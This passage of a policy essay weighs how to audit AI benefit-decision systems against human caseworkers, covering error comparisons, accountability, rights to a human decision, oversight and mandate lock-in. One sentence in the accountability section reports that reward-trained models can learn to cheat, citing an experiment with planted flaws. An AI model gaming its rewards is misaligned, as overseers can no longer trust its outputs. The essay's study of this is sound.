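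**Repeated errors** are a reason to scrutinise AI more than people. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding a rule that affects 2 percent of claims. A caseworker who misunderstands it harms 20 people. If one AI system decides all 10,000 claims and has the same chance of misunderstanding the rule, it will harm either nobody or 200 people.

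The expected number is 20 in both cases, but repetition makes the AI system's worst outcome much worse, because ten caseworkers would almost never all get the rule wrong unless they had learnt it from the same bad manual. Solove and Matsumi add that inconsistency can soften a bias, since a claimant whom one official dislikes may do better with the next. A test that catches the AI system's misunderstanding before launch protects ten times as many people as one that catches a single caseworker's. The office therefore has good reason to spend more on testing the system, and to test it again after each update.

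Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can have just as much reach. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a head of government can send an army to war. They conclude that scale matters because it raises the stakes, and that high stakes call for close scrutiny of people and machines alike. That seems right, and it means an instruction sent to every caseworker deserves as much testing as a model, since a rule like Robodebt's income averaging would have been wrong whether people or software applied it.

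**Blame and punishment** give no reason to scrutinise AI more or record people less, as long as somebody is accountable for the system. Unlike an AI system, a caseworker who cheats can lose her job. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need the threat of punishment because they have motives to misbehave, whereas machines have none. That argument was more convincing in 2018. Developers now train models with rewards, which can teach them to cheat, as Anthropic's experiment with planted flaws showed. Such systems need some safeguard other than the threat of dismissal.

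The people who build and use an AI system can still face consequences. Wood (2024) argues that someone is obviously responsible for almost every decision to deploy autonomous weapons. The same is true when a benefits office buys an AI system, and Bovens's definition of accountability applies to people and organisations. But when four companies each hold part of the evidence, a tribunal may be unable to establish which of them was at fault. The remedy is to name a responsible official before the system goes live and to give the tribunal power over the vendor's records. Longer explanations from the model would not give the tribunal anyone to hold responsible.

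**Shared human understanding** is a reason to scrutinise AI somewhat more, but it does not exempt people from keeping records. Some of that understanding is illusory, as the drip experiments showed. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, offers a better basis for that understanding. When someone gives a reason for a decision, she commits herself to it, and others will criticise her if her next decision contradicts it. She therefore tends to act consistently with the reason, even if it was not her real one at first.

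Follow-ups to the study in which experimenters secretly swapped photographs of faces provide some evidence for this. When people chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In a similar experiment, false feedback shifted people's political opinions for at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons.

Peters contrasts this with a program that predicts reoffending and a second program that explains the predictions. The second program might give age as the deciding factor when the first actually used ethnicity. Its explanations will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the second program has no effect on the first. An official who had given age as the reason, by contrast, would tend to start deciding by age.

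Peters admits that he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. The effect also concerns future decisions, so it would not help the man learn why the caseworker refused him in March. It works only if somebody can compare what she says now with what she said before, which is an argument for writing her reasons down.

Public decisions often also pass through committees and appeals, which can force people to defend their reasons. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this helps much. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if she gave a reason, even an empty one like "because I have to make copies". But the empty reason made no difference when she had 20 pages to copy instead of five. People may listen more carefully when a request is a bigger inconvenience, and an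 appeal panel can ask for the case file to check the reasons it is given.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between the caseworkers and the AI system would give both the same task, count the same harms, and put the same effort into looking for them.

The office could have caseworkers and the system decide the same claims, chosen at random from those that arrive, including the difficult ones. If it plans to have a caseworker approve each of the system's refusals, it should test that arrangement too, since a caseworker who defers to the system may add little. To compare harms, it should count wrong refusals, wrong payments, delays and the hours claimants spend under each, even though some of these appear in neither the caseworkers' records nor the system's.

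The effort spent looking for mistakes needs the most care in a comparison of people and machines. Suppose an AI system and a team of caseworkers each wrongly decide 500 of 10,000 claims. Software searches the AI system's log and finds 450 of its mistakes, while an auditor reads 200 of the caseworkers' files and finds ten of theirs. Someone who compared those totals would think the AI system was 45 times worse, even though only the search differed.

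The office can avoid this by reinvestigating a sample of claims from scratch, without relying on either record and without telling the investigators which decision was the machine's. Detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 3 percent would take about 1,500 claims, by the formula used earlier for approval rates. Each reinvestigation would check both the person's decision and the machine's. At two hours per claim, the sample would take 3,000 hours, which is a lot of work for one office but not for a ministry choosing a system for hundreds of offices.

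Better records should still count in the AI system's favour, and the office can measure their benefit separately. It could give one team of ordinary reviewers the caseworkers' files and another the AI system's logs, allow both teams the same number of hours, and compare the share of known mistakes each team finds. Suppose that, over a year, the AI system makes 400 mistakes and reviewers find 300, while the caseworkers make 300 and reviewers find 40. If the office corrects every mistake found, the AI system leaves 100 people with a wrong decision and the caseworkers leave 260. An auditor who compared only the number of mistakes made, or only the number found, would prefer the caseworkers.

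## From easier to audit to required

If an AI system would leave 100 people with a wrong decision and caseworkers would leave 260, a benefits office has a good reason to buy the system. Premise 5 is the stronger claim that the gain is large enough to justify a legislature, a court or an insurer taking the choice away from the office.

### The case for compulsion

The best material for defending such a rule comes from Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that governments already run on human algorithms, because brains process information through networks of neurons and officials follow procedures with set steps. They point out that people forget things, get tired, carry racial prejudice and, in committees, fall into groupthink. They therefore argue that software should be judged by whether it works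 better than the people now doing the job, not by whether it is perfect.

Slowness is another argument against relying on people. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, an essay by the same two writers in The Regulatory Review, mentions that the US tax authority estimated in early 2022 that it might still have 35 million returns from 2021 to process. It planned to hire up to 10,000 people to work through them.

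Coglianese predicts in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that people who now demand a human decision may one day demand a right to a machine's decision instead, at least where the machine does better. If the man whose claim the office refused in March had such a right, the office would have a duty to use the machine.

That duty would matter most where offices didn't want to switch. A claimant can't take his claim to a rival benefits office, and the office may prefer caseworkers because their thin files lead to fewer successful complaints and so, as in the earlier insurance example, a smaller bill for remedies. Claimants would gain from the AI system, but the decision to buy it rests with the office, which would pay more. Legislatures often respond to such situations with a legal requirement, such as making factories fit filters to their chimneys.

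This is a good argument for requiring the office to find and correct its mistakes, but it supports requiring AI only if nothing else would do that equally well. Coglianese and Lai themselves don't call for a general rule. They want officials to decide case by case, checking that a task has a clear goal and up-to-date data, and showing that the software improves on current practice. A national mandate would remove this case-by-case review for every office it covered. A system that works well on typed forms in one city might do badly in a district where most claimants send handwritten letters.

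### A right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision, which is close to the opposite of requiring AI. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. Such a right might let people appeal from a machine to a human reviewer, opt out of the machine altogether, or rely on a ban on machines for certain decisions. An AI mandate is compatible with the appeal but not with the opt-out or the ban.

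The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. An exception lets member countries authorise such decisions by law, with safeguards, so a parliament in the EU could still require benefits offices to use AI in place of people.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines and rejects four justifications for such a general right, beginning with accuracy. American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases, without promising each person a correct result. Where people and software can both do a task, Huq thinks the software will often make fewer mistakes.

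Huq then considers the wish to be heard. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The error was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that a person helped her but warns that adding human review to every case can create more errors than it removes. For example, when probation officers overrode a risk-assessment tool, the resulting predictions were less accurate.

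Another of Huq's examples is weaker. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq treats this as a warning about human discretion. But Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, points out that some decisions involve several values with no single best way to balance them. Two judges who give different sentences may both be within the range of reasonable answers, so a wider spread doesn't by itself show that judges made more mistakes. The studies that found growing racial disparities after 2005 are better evidence for Huq's view.

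The third justification is that the state should judge people as individuals. Huq illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees the blue screen has evidence about it at that moment, while its absent owner knows only that it is probably blue. Refusing a man benefits because most people on his street are over the savings limit would likewise rely on probability rather than evidence about him. Huq answers that software isn't limited to such inferences. It can read the man's bank statement, and a human caseworker can rely on a stereotype.

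Finally, human decisions may have wider benefits, such as slowing down a government that could otherwise easily investigate everybody. Huq takes this seriously, but doubts that a right to a human decision would restrain a government much, because it depends on scattered individuals choosing to use it.

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require sound training data and respect for due process, privacy and equality. This right applies where a government has chosen to let a machine decide. Rejecting a general ban on machine decisions doesn't create a duty to use them, just as rejecting a ban on private schools wouldn't oblige parents to pay for one. Huq also excludes decisions with an ethical element, which he thought in 2020 that machines could not make in the foreseeable future. Language models can now write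 a competent moral argument, but that doesn't settle whether a government should let them make the final decision.

### When the machine is right

Huq's reasoning does little to weaken a later defence of human decision-making by the philosopher Christine Susienka. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, she argues that people lose something when AI makes certain decisions about them, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert.

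Susienka relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. She argues that someone sentenced to life in prison, or denied cover for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it will do to that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A computer can't do this, and a judge who reads out a computer's sentence isn't doing it either. She adds that officials also lose something when computers decide, because judges who have to pass sentences themselves keep facing the question of whether the law is just.

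Better logs can't resolve this, because they can show that a decision was correct but not that anyone accepted responsibility for it. So in the cases Susienka has in mind, requiring AI would cause a loss that no audit would detect.

Her argument applies less well to caseworkers as they work now. The caseworker who refused the man in March spent eight minutes on his file and may never have thought about his rent. Huq notes that a rushed hearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating, and that some people would prefer an impersonal machine. Following Susienka's argument would mean giving caseworkers more time and authority, as well as keeping some decisions away from AI. She claims the right only for some high-stakes decisions and wants public debate to settle which.

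Tasioulas compares a cancer patient with a defendant sentenced by a robot judge. The patient may care only that the diagnosis is right, not who or what made it. The defendant loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because a fellow citizen no longer has to answer to him for it. Checking whether an income is over a limit resembles diagnosis, while deciding whether to make an exception for hardship is closer to sentencing. But it isn't always clear at first which kind of decision a claim needs. The claim from the man with the wrecked van looked like simple arithmetic until he explained where the €15,000 had come from.

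### How many more mistakes better records could justify

Suppose the office accepts that AI may decide ordinary claims. Better records could then make up for some extra mistakes, if the office corrected more of them. The number of harms left at the end of a year is

harms left = harms caused × (1 − share remedied).

In this invented example, caseworkers cause 100 harms a year and the office remedies 20 percent of them, leaving 80 unremedied. If the office remedies half of the AI system's harms, the system could cause almost 160 a year, nearly 60 percent more than the caseworkers, and still leave fewer than 80 unremedied.

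That assumes the log records every harm. If it records only 60 percent of them, and the office remedies half of those, the share remedied falls to 30 percent and the break-even point becomes 80 ÷ 0.7, or about 114.

| | Harms caused | Share remedied | Harms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| AI system with a complete log, at break-even | 160 | 50% | 80 |
| AI system whose log shows 60% of harms, at break-even | 114 | 30% | 80 |

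The result depends heavily on somebody using the log. In the earlier example, few people read the complete log, and it raised the number of remedies from 8 to 20 out of 500. On those figures, the AI system could make at most 512 mistakes before it left more people worse off, so the complete log would make up for only about a dozen extra mistakes.

The formula ignores how serious each harm is, so eighty short delays count the same as eighty evictions. It also treats a remedied harm as if it had never happened, though a man who gets his money after six months may already have lost his flat. If each remedied harm counts for a quarter of an unremedied one, the break-even point with a complete log drops from 160 to 136.

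The total doesn't show who is harmed either. If the AI system's remaining mistakes fell mainly on people who write poor English, the office might reject it even if its total were lower. The total also doesn't show repeated errors. A system that averages 114 harms a year might cause 100 in each of nine years and 240 in the tenth, when it misreads a new rule.

The most important omission is that the office has other options besides AI and its current practice. Suppose it improved the caseworkers' records enough to remedy 35 percent of their harms instead of 20, leaving 65 unremedied. The AI system's break-even point would then fall to 130 harms with the complete log and to about 93 with the partial one, so with the partial log it would have to cause less harm than the caseworkers to be worth having.

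### Better evidence without a mandate

The mildest alternative is to let each office choose whether to use AI but require all of them to publish their results. Each office would have a sample of its claims reinvestigated in the same way and report its errors, delays and corrections, whether people or software made the decisions. Good systems could spread because other offices saw them working. This would be slow, and an office with bad results might still refuse to change, but a ministry could then use the evidence to act against it.

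Recording people is faster, but it has drawbacks that don't arise when recording what software does. It takes away some of the caseworker's privacy and shows her that her employer doesn't trust her. It can also make people less candid. A caseworker whose manager can replay her calls may stop telling claimants that a colleague's refusal looks wrong and is worth appealing. A woman may not mention a violent partner on a recorded line. The benefits are also uncertain. Body cameras changed average police behaviour little, and electronic logs kept truckers within their permitted hours but may have led some to speed.

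Most of these drawbacks come from recording the worker. Storing the documents she relied on and a short signed statement of her reasons would have preserved the bank statement in the man's case and avoided those drawbacks.

Written reasons are more useful if the claimant can challenge them. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for whole systems. Huq, in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, is wary of relying on individual appeals. His example is the exam grades that a computer predicted in 2020 after the tests were cancelled because of the pandemic. Wealthier families were better placed to appeal, whether or not the grade was wrong, so appeals could widen the gap between rich and poor pupils. He prefers compulsory audits of the whole system.

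An office can do both. An audit would be more likely to reveal that the system misreads a certain kind of bank statement, but only the claimant could explain that the money was for a van. To reduce the unfairness Huq describes, the office could search for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds and correct them, including those of people who never complained.

The office could also leave decisions to caseworkers and use AI to check them. With the accuracy assumed earlier, the software would flag 450 of the 500 wrong decisions along with 95 correct ones. A second caseworker would decide those 545 claims afresh, without seeing the software's answer, so that she couldn't copy it. If she got 80 percent of them right, she would correct 360 mistakes and introduce 19 new ones, leaving 159 wrong decisions instead of 500.

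This works only if the office keeps the documents behind each decision. A law requiring such a check would technically mandate AI, but it would leave the caseworkers in their jobs.

### Keeping a person in charge

Another common compromise is for AI to recommend a decision and a person to approve it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend something like this. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

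Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. Some defer to the machine, as when London police officers using live facial recognition judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. Others overrule it in harmful ways. American judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green cites an exception, a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania whose mistakes staff often caught.

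A benefits system in Michigan shows that human involvement can reduce errors and still leave too many. Between 2013 and 2015, a program called MiDAS labelled 40,195 unemployment claims fraudulent, and about 85 percent of the accusations were false. According to Psyche, about 44 percent were false when people worked with the system. Huq rightly calls that not much better than flipping a coin, but at that rate about 16,000 fewer of the 40,195 accusations would have been false. The comparison is rough because people may have handled different cases.

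Reviewers under time pressure are less likely to check a decision carefully before approving it. In Nevada, officials planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and evidence, for a human referee to sign or revise. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes the goal of cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read a long transcript in five minutes, so her signature would be weak evidence that the ruling was right.

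Green worries that weak oversight makes a bad system look safe, while the agency and the vendor shift the blame to whoever signed off. He would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task, give evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. An AI mandate would instead make the agency use the system whether or not it could justify doing so. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, likewise concludes that the European right has failed, and looks for ways to involve people before, after and "above" an automated decision as well as during it.

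### What only a mandate takes away

An office that chooses AI can reverse that decision, and other offices can choose differently. A mandate that covers every office leaves no people doing the same work to compare the system with. The trucking study, for example, depended on a control group of carriers that the mandate barely affected. If every benefits office switched at once, researchers could compare the AI system only with caseworkers' past results, which would become less useful as the rules and the claimants changed.

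The office could keep the comparison going at modest cost. In a year, the equivalent of one and a half full-time caseworkers could decide the 1,500 claims needed for the earlier comparison, alongside the system. A ministry with hundreds of offices could spread the same sample across all of them.

Preserving the skills to take over again would cost more. If the office stopped hiring and a fifth of its ten caseworkers left each year, about three would remain after five years, and they would be out of practice. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, cites pilots whose ability to interpret unusual data and keep track of their position declined after autopilots arrived. Froomkin and colleagues expect that if machines replaced doctors in a specialty such as radiology, demand for those doctors could eventually shrink to almost nothing, and students who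 care about salary would avoid the field. A hospital that later discovered a serious fault in its software might then find few radiologists to hire.

A mandate also takes away the option to leave. Coglianese notes that customers who use eBay's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. That is good evidence that they like the system, because they could shop elsewhere. If claimants had to accept an AI decision, their coming back the next year would not show that they liked the system.

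The office would lose its bargaining power too. It can now tell a vendor that it will keep its caseworkers unless the contract gives it a full copy of the log every night. If the law required AI and only two vendors were approved, it could not carry out that threat. A mandate meant to make decisions easier to audit could therefore leave the office with less control over the records, unless the law also set the terms on which vendors must hand them over.

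Without a mandate, a city can abandon an AI tool that works better than people do. Huq recounts how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool in 2018 that was very good at predicting which homes had dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found far fewer dangerous pipes per search. A mandate would have prevented that mistake, but the city could measure it only because it had results from both methods.

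### Mandates that are easy or hard to undo

Suppose a ministry chose a third of its offices by lottery and required them to use an AI system for income checks for three years, after which the rule would expire unless parliament renewed it. The other offices would serve as a comparison and keep experienced staff. If the system did badly, the ministry could end the experiment and send caseworkers to the offices that needed them. The chosen offices would still have no choice about using AI, but the ministry would learn from the requirement and could reverse it.

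A law that required AI in every office from the same day, with no end date, would be much harder to undo. The ministry would close offices, dismiss caseworkers and rebuild its other software around the new system. Crootof, writing about courts that combine human judges and AI, calls the general danger technological-legal lock-in. A rule becomes harder to change once programmers turn it into software, because of habit, sunk costs and lobbying by those who profit from the system. Officials may also come to believe that the job can only be done the way the program allows. If a menu has no entry for an insurance payout, for example, they may think they have no way to exempt one.

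Crootof recommends frequent compulsory updates, a planned end to each system's life and a separate budget for both. She accepts that some lock-in is useful, because a society may want to protect a rule from gradual erosion. For example, a prejudiced official would find it harder to bend a savings limit fixed in software. That is a much better reason to lock in a rule everyone has had time to examine than one nobody has tried.

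Mandates that nobody votes for may be the hardest to reverse. Procurement rules are the easiest of these to undo, since a ministry can drop its requirement when the contract ends. Pressure from liability and insurance is harder to undo because it builds up through many separate judgments and policies, none of which has an expiry date. Froomkin and colleagues want to change liability law for doctors. The equivalent for benefits would be a statute saying that an office isn't negligent merely because a caseworker decided the claim. If parliament waited until courts had ruled otherwise for ten years, the statute would come too late, because the offices would no longer have any caseworkers.
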